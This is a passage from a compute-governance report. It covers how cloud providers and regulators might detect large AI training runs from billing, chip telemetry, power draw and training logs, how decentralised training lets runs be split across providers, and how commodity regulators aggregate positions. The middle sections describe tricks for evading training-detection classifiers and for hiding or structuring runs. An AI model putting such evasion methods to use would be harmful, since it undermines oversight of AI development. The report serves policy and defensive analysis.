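Providers don't normally read their customers' code or data, and their terms of service limit when they may. But they collect a lot of other information to bill customers and keep machines running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) drew on six interviews with providers to assess how much of this information could help a regulator. The table combines the signals from that paper with Heim and Egan's. The row on power follows the model that *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used to simulate a data centre, and the row on storage is based on how checkpoints work.

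| Signal | Training a large model | Fine-tuning | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and hours | Thousands of chips on one fast network, for weeks | Usually far fewer chips, for less time | Many small groups of chips, which can be far apart |
| Chip activity | Steady, apart from failures | Steady, but soon over | Follows demand, often dipping at night |
| Traffic between chips | Heavy, repeating at every step across the cluster | The same pattern among fewer chips | Mostly within each small group |
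| Traffic to the outside | Little | Little | A constant stream to many addresses |
| Power draw | Dips about once a second | Slower and deeper dips | Irregular |
| Storage | Large checkpoints at regular intervals | Fewer or smaller checkpoints | Reads the model, rarely writes it |

The number of chips a customer rents and the hours it uses them are harder to fake than power draw or network traffic, because the customer can't train on chips it hasn't rented. It can change its power draw or traffic by rearranging the work, but this usually slows training.

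Providers could also measure operations directly instead of estimating them from bills, which don't show utilisation or numerical precision. Chips contain performance counters that record how many instructions they execute and at what precision. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that collecting this much detail on a single customer would be unusual. The count would still give only an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model.

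Reinforcement learning does not fit neatly into one column of the table, because generating the model's attempts at tasks looks like serving users. The attempts stay inside the data centre, so a lack of outside traffic is a clue that the customer is training, but a company that generates synthetic data or runs large safety tests also produces little outside traffic.

### How well do classifiers work?

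In 2024 the best evidence came from a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs on a university supercomputer. Classifiers trained on it could tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. *Governing Through the Cloud* warned that commercial data centres would be messier, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports much more relevant tests. Once a second, the researchers recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU and built a classifier to distinguish training from other workloads. It was 98.2% accurate, with false alarms on 3.06% of the samples that weren't training. It did almost as well with five seconds of readings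 as with thirty.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to evade the classifier. In the last round, the evader could study how it worked. One trick was to run four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second samples, so that neither sample was mostly training. Another was to run a copy of the classifier and pause training whenever its estimate reached 30%. Such tricks escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After the classifier was retrained on some of these tricks, it caught 43% to 87% of the runs that used tricks it hadn't seen. It caught at least 99.6% of runs spread over several chips, because the chips have to exchange data, which is hard to disguise.

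In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured a chip's input current externally, so the customer's software couldn't falsify the readings. They recorded 930 five-second samples on one Nvidia H200, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier was 97% accurate on models it hadn't been trained on. The best clue was that the chip briefly draws less power when training updates the model's parameters, a step limited by memory speed.

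The disguise that was hardest to detect in both studies was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters, mixed with heavy ordinary serving. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught 48% to 88% of these samples when its training data didn't include the disguise. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power raised this to at least 98%. Their four disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, which a developer with a 90-day run would notice.

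That disguise closely resembles ordinary reinforcement learning, which also alternates short updates with long stretches of generation. Neither study lists reinforcement learning among its normal training runs. As developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, this becomes the most important gap in the evidence.

A provider can also ask the customer what it is running and check the answer. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the supply current of an H200 while it was idle or serving a small model, then flagged any current that looked different. The method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden in the serving, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But it depends on the customer running only the declared workload during the initial recording. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute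 recording used to set the alarm level, the monitor stopped detecting training that shared the chip with serving, and the inspector got no warning that it had failed.

One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would amount to more than 1,100 false alarms an hour across 10,000 chips. A provider would have to combine readings from many chips before alerting anyone.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham tried to detect large training runs with a power meter on a whole facility. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips compute at the same time and then exchange results, so the building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Their software follows this rhythm even when its speed changes. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods without a large run. That would mean about three false alarms a day. Combining the evidence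 over a day cut the rate to roughly one false alarm per thousand days.

Varying the amount of work in each training step was the best disguise. It hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the software still detected 87% of such runs within a day. In a small test, training this way took 93% more compute to reach the same quality. All the power data were simulated, however, and a large enough battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm in power use. Innocent work, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, can also produce the same rhythm.

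Power draw is a much weaker guide to how much computing a customer has done than to whether the customer is training a model. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) shows that two jobs can draw identical power while performing different numbers of operations, if one uses more energy per operation. A provider might therefore detect a training run from its power draw without being able to tell whether the run has passed 10^26 operations.

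So far, the chip-level experiments have used single servers with at most eight chips. Large training runs should be easier to recognise, since synchronised activity across thousands of chips is hard to hide, but nobody has published a test on a commercial cluster of that size with a customer trying to evade detection.

### What leasing, resale and rescheduling hide

| Arrangement | What the chips' owner can still measure | What it loses |
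|---|---|---|
| Bare-metal lease | Chips, hours, power, network traffic | Reliable readings from inside the servers |
| Reseller in between | Power and traffic, and sometimes chip readings | Who is using which chips |
| Customer's own scheduler | Power, traffic and activity on each chip | The list of jobs |
| Spot job that resumes elsewhere | Hours per account, short samples of activity | One continuous record of the job |

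In a bare-metal lease, the customer gets the whole server and installs its own operating system. Rahman and Tajdari's method is less reliable here because the customer's software could block or fake the readings. The provider would have to rely on traffic patterns and outside sensors, since it still controls the network and the power supply. Large developers often want bare metal for good reasons, including speed and secrecy, so the biggest customers' chips may be the least visible to the provider.

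When a reseller rents out another company's chips, the evidence is split between the two companies. The owner might detect training on 4,000 chips without knowing whether one customer or twenty are renting them. The reseller knows its customers but may have no access to the power meters or network switches. If network traffic shows that all 4,000 chips exchange results at every step, they are almost certainly working on one model, whoever is renting them.

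How much a provider can learn about a customer's jobs depends on who runs the scheduler. If the provider runs it, the scheduler's log shows which job used which chips and when, which is better evidence than an invoice. If the customer runs it, the provider has to infer the jobs from each chip's activity. AI chips rarely serve two customers at the same moment, so the provider can at least tell whose activity it is measuring.

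A classifier that needs five seconds of data can recognise training in a spot job that runs for only 20 minutes. It is harder to connect that job to the one that continues the training on other machines an hour later. The provider can usually link the two by account name, or by storage, because the new job has to load the old one's checkpoint. But if the customer copies the checkpoint to another provider's data centre and resumes there, the first provider can't see that the training continued.

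In a building with fifty tenants, a facility power meter could show that a large training run was under way, but the provider would need network or billing records to find out which customer was running it.

### Five real cases among 205 alarms

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Take an invented example. A group of providers has 10,000 large customers, and five of them are training models above the threshold. A detector catches 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else:

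**real cases flagged: 5 × 0.95 ≈ 5**

**false alarms: 9,995 × 0.02 ≈ 200**

The detector flags about 205 customers, of whom only one in 43 is above the threshold. It also has a 23% chance of missing at least one of the five customers above the threshold. If it tests everyone again each month and its errors are independent, it will flag more than 2,100 customers below the threshold at least once in a year.

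A rule requiring providers to send every alarm directly to the government would therefore be a bad one. Officials would receive 200 reports about companies that had done nothing reportable, and would soon stop reading them carefully. Those companies could also fairly complain that their suppliers had reported them based on a guess.

Human review is manageable at this scale. If each case took a day, one person could review 205 in most of a working year. The reviewer could compare the alarm with the customer's contract, check how many chips were exchanging data, and ask the customer to explain. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests a similar procedure, in which the provider would identify anyone using a cluster large enough for frontier training, ask what it is for, and check the answer with automatic classification. People would follow up the doubtful cases.

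The best way to reduce false alarms is to check the bills first. If only 50 of the 10,000 customers used enough chip-hours to reach the threshold, the same detector would flag about six of them, and about five of those would actually be training a large model. It makes sense for providers to report very large usage automatically, because they measure it directly, and to use the detector only to decide whom to question. Checking bills can miss a customer who splits a training run between sellers, because their usage at each one may fall below the threshold.

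The example also makes detection look easier than it is. Its 2% false alarms are customers wrongly flagged as being above the threshold, but the classifiers described earlier only separate training from other work. Thousands of customers legitimately train small models, and correctly flagging them as "training" wouldn't show which runs are large. A real system would therefore also have to estimate the size of each run. A customer hiding a run would also be harder to catch than the average 95% implies.

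### Customers' secrets

Developers have good reasons to dislike this kind of monitoring. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent chips to companies whose models compete with their own. These providers could learn from detailed readings when a rival had started a big run and how efficiently its chips were working. Outside sensors may reveal even more. Gargiulo and Kulp point to earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover a model's structure and parameters. Monitoring for regulators could therefore create a new way to steal models.

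European customers may also not want an American provider passing their records to the US government. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that providers keep most data to themselves and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects honest customers but relies on the provider's judgment, and some providers have invested heavily in their customers and would have little reason to look hard for violations. The paper's proposed safeguards include whistleblower schemes and direct inspections.

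Confidential computing might avoid some of this. The customer's work runs in a protected part of the chip that the provider can't read, and the hardware signs a statement about what ran there. Nvidia's H100 already has some of the necessary parts, including secret keys built in at the factory. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that these systems didn't yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, which rules out using them for frontier training.

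*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a company to prove that it had not trained a large model. The company's chips would issue a signed receipt for each job, and the receipts would have to add up to the chips' full capacity. Suppose a developer rents 70 million H100-hours and says it trained ten models with 7 million hours each. If the receipts cover only 55 million hours, the missing 15 million are enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have to account for them. The inspector needs to know which receipts belong to the same model, but not what the model is or what data went into it.

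*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that this needs a meter on the chip that the owner can't tamper with. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), current commercial GPUs lack trustworthy usage monitoring. Software can already sign records without special chips. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that ties the type of chip, the start and finish times and a fingerprint of the training log to the finished model file. Such a signature proves that nobody has changed the record since it was signed, but not that the developer told the truth or that there were no unrecorded runs.

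### Checking the training log

The most complete proposal for catching a developer that lies is still the one by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind). It works like this:

1. At random moments, each chip saves a copy of the model parameters in its memory. It also stores a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the copy.
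2. The developer keeps a training transcript, containing the data, the settings and regular checkpoints.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check them for tampering and collect the hashes.
4. The developer supplies the transcript that produced each saved copy. Inspectors test it, for instance by re-running short stretches of training to see whether they lead to the next checkpoint.

An accurate training transcript shows how much compute was used to train the model. Attempts to fake one should fail, because the false transcript would have to lead to the exact parameters found on the chip, and it should be extremely difficult to find a second plausible training history that does.

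Inspectors wouldn't need to visit many chips. Suppose 32,500 of an owner's 100,000 H100s are working on one model, and each saves a copy of it every ten days on average. A chip picked at random has about a 31% chance of having worked on the model and saved a copy in the past 30 days. Checking seven randomly picked chips gives a better than 90% chance of finding at least one copy. Copies from before the model reached the threshold wouldn't prove a violation, so Shavit promises to catch only runs that reach twice the limit. A government could allow for this by setting the inspection limit at half the legal one.

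Smaller runs hidden in larger fleets take much more work to find. Shavit estimated that finding a 10^25 FLOP run among 10 million chips would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the work would require 232 people, slightly fewer than the number of nuclear inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Under Shavit's scheme, the saved copies would stay with the chip after a spot job had moved on or a lease had ended, which is an advantage in a rental market. But the transcript belongs to whoever did the training. If the chip's owner rented it to a reseller, the inspectors would have a fingerprint but not know whom to ask about it, so the scheme needs good rental records as well as good chips.

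Shavit left other problems open. The chip has to identify which part of its memory holds the model. Developers won't hand over their data and parameters, so the inspection has to work without revealing them. Two legitimate runs of the same training code can also give slightly different results. Because nobody could reliably tell AI training from work such as climate modelling, some chips would have to be exempt. The classifiers of 2026 have made the most progress on that last problem.

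The chip part of the scheme has moved slowly. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated saving parameters on the chip as moderately feasible and one to five years away. They propose re-running parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. Inspectors would then not receive the transcript, but rival companies or governments would have to agree on a data centre.

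Cryptographers are trying to remove the need for trust with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes several systems that do this for training, but the proofs become much harder to produce when they must cover every step of a training run. In 2023 Shavit dismissed cryptographic methods as too inefficient for the largest models.

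Methods for checking transcripts are more developed. In Liu's *Training Witnesses* (2026), the trainer records quick fingerprints of the model's behavior during training, and the checker occasionally asks for a stretch of the training to be replayed. More replays make cheating less likely to succeed. The method added little overhead on models of up to 2 billion parameters. Even trained on 10 trillion tokens, a 2-billion-parameter model would take only about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/800 of California's threshold. Liu designed the method for researchers who want others to trust their results, so it checks only runs that someone has declared. A developer hiding a run would not take part, and catching it would still depend on the chips or the provider's records.

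## Can one training run be spread over many providers?

A provider's records and sensors cover only its own machines, so a developer could train one model on several providers' chips and stay under a threshold at each. Slow links between data centres used to make this impractical. Newer training methods need far less communication, and several groups have used them to train models over ordinary internet connections. Those models are still far smaller than the ones that compute thresholds target.

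### Why ordinary training wants one building

The earlier example of a thousand scattered chips used data parallelism. In this method, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and computes gradients, which indicate how to adjust each parameter. The groups must average their gradients after every step. The chips may exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

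Suppose two sites train a model with 70 billion parameters, and each step takes 10 seconds. At 16 bits per parameter the gradients come to 140 gigabytes, so each site must send:

**140 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 seconds = 112 Gbit/s**

With many sites, the usual method of averaging nearly doubles this. Prime Intellect, a start-up that trains models on scattered machines, puts the speed of links between such sites at 0.2 to 100 Gbit/s, so even the fastest would be too slow. Home connections are much slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way at 60 megabits a second would take 5,000 years.

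If the two sites exchange results once every 500 steps instead, they have 5,000 seconds to send the same 140 gigabytes:

**140 GB × 8 ÷ 5,000 seconds ≈ 0.22 Gbit/s**

This assumes that the chips keep training while the data moves. If they stop and wait, they will be idle half the time at that speed and about 10% of the time at 2 Gbit/s. Google researchers got similar results when they simulated training a 405-billion-parameter model (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*). To keep the chips busy half the time, ordinary training needed 126.5 Gbit/s, while training that exchanged results every 300 steps needed 0.7 Gbit/s.

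### How DiLoCo works

The difficulty with infrequent exchanges is that the copies of the model drift apart, and averaging them can produce a worse model. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a method that largely avoids this. DiLoCo stands for "distributed low-communication", and it works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters and its own share of the training data.
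2. Each site trains alone for several hundred steps, using a standard optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes).
3. Each site calculates the difference between its starting and final parameters, and the sites average these differences.
4. A second, "outer" optimiser uses the average to update the starting parameters. It also takes earlier rounds into account, so it moves further in directions on which successive rounds agree.
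5. Every site receives the updated parameters and begins another round.

If θ is the shared starting point, θᵢ is where site i finished, and there are k sites, the average in step 3 is:

**Δ = (1/k) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)]**

In the main experiment, eight workers exchanged results every 500 steps while training a 150-million-parameter model. Its perplexity was 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 from ordinary training with the same compute. However, the largest model Douillard and colleagues tested had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1-405B has.

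Charles and colleagues tested models with up to 10 billion parameters, with sites exchanging results every 30 steps. They found that the loss of quality grows with the number of sites but shrinks with model size. With eight sites, the model's error in predicting text was 3.9% higher than with ordinary training at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. On their fitted curve for ordinary training, these errors are equivalent to wasting about 55% and 20% of the compute. At 10 billion parameters, two sites did slightly better than ordinary training, while four sites did 0.29% worse, equivalent to wasting about 6% of the compute.

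Later methods also reduce the amount of data in each exchange. Streaming DiLoCo sends the parameters in portions while training continues and stores each number in 4 bits. Epoch AI says this reduces the bandwidth a hundredfold compared with ordinary data parallelism. SparseLoCo sends only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096 and carries the rest over to later rounds.

In Google's newest version, sites don't have to wait for one another. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. In tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% for ordinary training. Google also combined two generations of its chips in one run without reducing the model's performance. Mismatched chips and slow links were among the reported reasons SpaceX gave up on training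 across its three sites, and this method reduces both problems.

### The largest runs so far

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways of using these methods. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates distant sites. In decentralised training, many participants contribute their own machines, with no central body in charge. A developer that secretly rents from ten providers is doing distributed training, but most of the published evidence comes from projects closer to the decentralised kind.

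The table lists four such runs, including the largest. The totals use the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Machines | Parameters | Tokens | Total FLOP | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 sites with 8 H100s each | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Computing 82% of the time |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | Invited participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | – |
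| Covenant-72B (2026) | Up to 20 sites at a time, most with 8 B200s | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 63% of a central H100 run |

The sites in the Covenant run trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained with nearly twice as much compute. Covenant scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and Meta's model scored 65.6%. Meta's model did better on several other tests. The two used different data and training recipes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet. It does show that such a run can produce a reasonably good model. That wasn't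 obvious from Consilience, which scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also splits the model itself. The system divided Pluralis-8B into seven stages and gave each contributor only one, so a home computer could take part without holding the whole model. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over the 40 days.

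Covenant-72B would need about 21 times as much compute to reach the European threshold and 210 times as much to reach California's. Grok 4 took roughly a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Google's 12-billion-parameter model is also well below both thresholds, since training it on even 10 trillion tokens would take only 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Marin, an open research project with donated GPUs, began a larger run in September. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token and will train on 18 trillion tokens. That comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times Covenant-72B's total.

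But the comparison with Grok 4 may be too reassuring. If most of 2026's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, a developer might get close to the frontier with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 60 times Covenant's total.

### How far could internet training grow?

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that compute for the largest decentralised training runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. At twentyfold annual growth, the largest decentralised run would reach roughly 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, the largest run in the table, used about a twentieth of that compute.

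Epoch thinks training over the internet at frontier scale is probably technically feasible, and that gathering enough chips is the bigger obstacle. It looked at two very large networks of volunteers or independent owners. Folding@home, whose volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The machines that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and AI hardware of the same value could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch concludes that decentralised projects are unlikely to gather enough compute for frontier training this decade.

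That conclusion doesn't cover a developer with $250 million to spend on renting chips. Such a developer doesn't need volunteers or home connections, and can choose data centres with fast links. Epoch's view that the training is technically feasible applies to that developer, but its doubts about recruiting enough participants don't.

Large companies already train across several sites when they have a reason to. Kryś and colleagues cite GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained in more than one data centre, and expect power shortages to make this more common. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, but expects companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses first. Meta seems to be doing so. In *Inside Prometheus*, Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) credit its Muse models to a gigawatt-scale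 supercluster. A company that trains openly has little reason to accept the extra difficulty of using many small sites, so a run spread over ten unrelated providers would be unusual.

### Work that divides easily

Reinforcement learning is much easier to divide. Most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which sites can do without communicating with one another. Each site needs a recent copy of the model and returns text and scores, which take up little space. Kryś and colleagues say there can easily be a thousand passes through the model for each update of its parameters. They also say that one high-end Apple desktop has enough memory to run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

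Sending each new version of the model to every site can be slow. A 500-gigabyte checkpoint takes more than an hour at 1 Gbit/s. But *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (Jiang) notes that fewer than 1% of the stored values may change from one version to the next. Sending 1% of the file takes about 40 seconds. Sites can also work from a version that is a few steps out of date.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, is the largest public example. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part, and the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than the model it started from, though they aren't sure that decentralisation was the cause. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

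This makes it harder for providers to count compute. Take a model that uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP to learn from text and 6 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, of which four-fifths goes into generating attempts. The developer does the generation at 20 outside providers and everything else at one main site:

| Where | Work | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Main site | Learning from text, updating the model | 5.2 × 10^25 |
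| Each of 20 providers | Generating attempts | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| All sites together | | 10^26 |

EU and California law both count all of this compute, but the main site's records cover only about half of it. Each outside provider sees only generation, which looks much like serving users, so a training detector there would correctly find no training.

A rule for providers should therefore count all of a customer's chip-hours, whatever the chips appear to be doing. Generation uses chips inefficiently, so 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 10% utilisation takes about 6.7 million H100-hours. A provider that assumed 40% utilisation would estimate 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the true figure, and would look at the customer sooner. But the same assumption would also flag more companies that only serve users.

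### Structuring, applied to compute

Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training makes it more feasible for a developer to keep each part of a training job below a reporting threshold by running the parts at different cloud providers in parallel. In finance, splitting a payment this way is called structuring. They think providers might detect it from the amount of data leaving a site and the addresses it goes to, but that this would be difficult unless providers share information. They also warn that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly to deal with the risk. One of them, Egan, also co-wrote the 2023 know-your-customer proposal.

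They think compute still matters. Low-communication methods change where a developer can find chips, but training the model still takes at least as many operations. Companies with the most chips can also adopt any method that works.

The legal thresholds apply to a model's total training compute, wherever the chips are. Splitting a run across providers to stay under a limit therefore helps only a developer that is willing to conceal the total, or one that faces a separate limit at each provider. The US remote-access rule sets such a limit, though it combines data centres that count as linked.

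Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic. They consider disguised workloads and two ways of splitting a run: in sequence, where the developer trains at one provider and then carries the half-finished model to the next, and in parallel. For 10^26 FLOP in 90 days on H100s, ten providers would each supply:

| Method | Chips at each provider | Time at each | FLOP at each |
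|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 32,500 | 9 days | 10^25 |
| In parallel | 3,250 | 90 days | 10^25 |

Seferis and Fist consider sequential splitting the most economical, because the training hardly changes. The developer needs no new algorithm and only has to move a checkpoint between providers. But few companies have 32,500 connected chips to spare, and a request to rent that many for nine days would stand out.

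The detection scheme assumes that fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training, that all of them identify their customers, and that they report large jobs to one another or to a central body. It also assumes that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, so the scheme succeeds if it forces a hidden run to take three years or more.

The limit of ten providers is reasonable for a cluster of 32,500 chips. It is much less reasonable for 3,250 chips, because parallel splitting lets smaller companies and resellers supply a piece of the run, and the reporting scheme would have to include them too. Not all American providers have to identify their customers, either. Seferis and Fist show that detection is possible if governments first set up most of the reporting and customer identification it depends on.

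The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to advanced AI development, has studied the harder case of a developer with its own hidden sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers could arrange their hardware to avoid rules aimed at large clusters. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods would make such an operation very unlikely to stay secret. One method is inspection, since evidence at one site can lead inspectors to the others. This conclusion assumes an international agreement that lets inspectors enter data centres, and none exists.

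Mueller takes the most sceptical view. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes him as calling AI compute "just distributed computing". He thinks governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure. That is true if the aim is to stop anyone, anywhere, from training a model like Pluralis-8B. A rule aimed at 10^26 FLOP is easier to enforce, because someone still has to rent tens of thousands of chips for months.

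### What splitting costs the developer

Epoch AI interprets the results from Charles and colleagues as showing that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. At that rate, a developer with ten sites would need about 1.6 times as much compute for an equally good model. A model that takes 70 million H100-hours at one site would need about 110 million across ten, which adds roughly $95 million to $140 million at the prices given earlier. The penalty shrank as the models grew, so it may be smaller for a large model, but the tests stopped at 10 billion parameters. The extra cost might deter a start-up, but it would matter less to a government or to a company that badly wanted to avoid attention.

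DiLoCo's memory requirement excludes most home computers but not a data centre with 3,250 chips. Every site must hold a whole copy of the model and the running averages used to train it. At 14 bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 14 terabytes, the memory of 175 H100s, before any working space. Even the 758 H100s allowed under the remote-access rule have about 60 terabytes.

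Splitting a run across sites makes it less vulnerable to hardware failures. When all the chips work in step, one failure can stop the whole run, as happened hundreds of times while Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B. When the sites run separately, a failure stops only the site where it occurs. Douillard reports that in a simulation with frequent hardware failures, 88% of training time was useful with Decoupled DiLoCo, compared with 27% with ordinary training. The method can therefore use capacity that a provider may take back at short notice, which makes more of the short-term market suitable for training.

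Keeping the model's parameters secret is a more serious problem for the developer, because anyone who copies them gets a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. With DiLoCo, every site holds a complete copy, and a site that generates attempts for reinforcement learning also needs one. With ten providers, the developer has to trust ten sets of administrators, and hackers have ten places to attack. Encrypted processing wasn't ready for frontier-scale jobs as of April 2026. Avraham and colleagues avoided complete copies by giving each participant only part of the model, but their run was less efficient and their model had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

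Each additional provider also raises the chance that the run is reported. Suppose, for illustration, that each provider independently has a 10% chance of noticing and reporting the run. The chance that at least one does so is 65% with ten providers and 99% with 43, the number of 758-chip sites needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. On Epoch's simple extrapolation, matching the quality of a centralised run of that size would take more than 100 such sites.

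But 10% may be far too high. A provider renting out 3,250 chips for training sees a large, legal job. The traffic isn't much of a warning either, since each site in the Covenant run sent only one or two gigabytes per round. No provider can tell from its own records that nine others have the same customer, so using more providers makes discovery much more likely only if someone compares records across them.

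## How do commodity regulators add up positions held in many accounts?

US commodity regulators have compared records across brokers for decades, because a trader who wants to dominate the market for corn or natural gas can split trades among several accounts. They cap the number of contracts one trader may hold and have detailed rules about whose contracts to add together.

### What a position limit caps

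A trader's position is the number of futures contracts the trader has bought or sold and not yet closed out. A trader who has bought contracts is "long" and gains when the price rises, while one who has sold them is "short" and gains when it falls. A position limit caps the difference between a trader's long and short contracts in one commodity.

Position limits matter most in the spot month, the period just before a contract expires, when sellers may have to deliver the goods. Suppose the warehouses that serve the Chicago corn contract can supply 24 million bushels, enough for 4,800 contracts of 5,000 bushels each. A trader who holds 6,000 contracts to buy corn can demand more than the warehouses have, and sellers who can't deliver will have to buy back their contracts at whatever price the trader names. This is called a squeeze, and it also hurts farmers and food companies that use the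 futures price in their own contracts.

The CFTC therefore sets each spot-month limit at or below 25% of the estimated deliverable supply, meaning the amount of the commodity that meets the contract's standards and could readily reach the delivery points. For corn the limit is 1,200 contracts, a quarter of the 4,800 in the example. CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives* lists limits for 25 types of contract, including 6,000 contracts for gold and 2,000 for natural gas. The limit for crude oil falls from 6,000 to 4,000 over the last few days of trading.

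Outside the spot month, federal limits cover only nine farm contracts. The usual limit is 10% of the first 50,000 contracts outstanding and 2.5% of the rest. If 250,000 contracts are outstanding, one trader may hold up to 10,000.

Companies that use futures to reduce a business risk can exceed the limits. A cereal maker that needs 10 million bushels of corn can buy 2,000 contracts to fix its price, because the contracts stand in for corn it will buy. The CFTC also exempts certain trades that bet on the difference between two prices, and traders who take over a failing firm's positions.

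The hedging exemption depends on why a company trades, so officials have to check the reasons it gives. According to a 1954 decision in the CFTC's archive, officials accused a maker of corn products of holding 3.65 million bushels of corn futures when the limit was 2 million. They said only 207,000 bushels were genuine hedges. BIS will have the same difficulty checking the reasons companies give when they claim its exemption for recommender systems.

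### Whose contracts count together

If the limits applied to each account separately, a trader could get round them by opening more accounts. An older version of the aggregation rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation of positions* (2003), requires officials to treat linked positions as if "a single individual" held them. The current version is in CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016). A trader must add its own positions to:

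- any positions whose trading it controls, whoever owns them;
- all the positions of a company or account in which it owns 10% or more;
- the positions of anyone it acts with under an agreement, including an unspoken one;
- positions it holds through several funds or accounts that follow substantially identical strategies.

Under the 10% test, an owner with 12% of a company has to count all of that company's contracts, not just 12% of them. But there are broad exemptions. Under one of them, according to a CFTC staff letter, owners of 10% or more generally don't have to count a company's positions if, among other conditions, neither side knows of the other's trading decisions, they trade independently, and they don't share the staff who control trading. A senior officer has to certify that the company qualifies.

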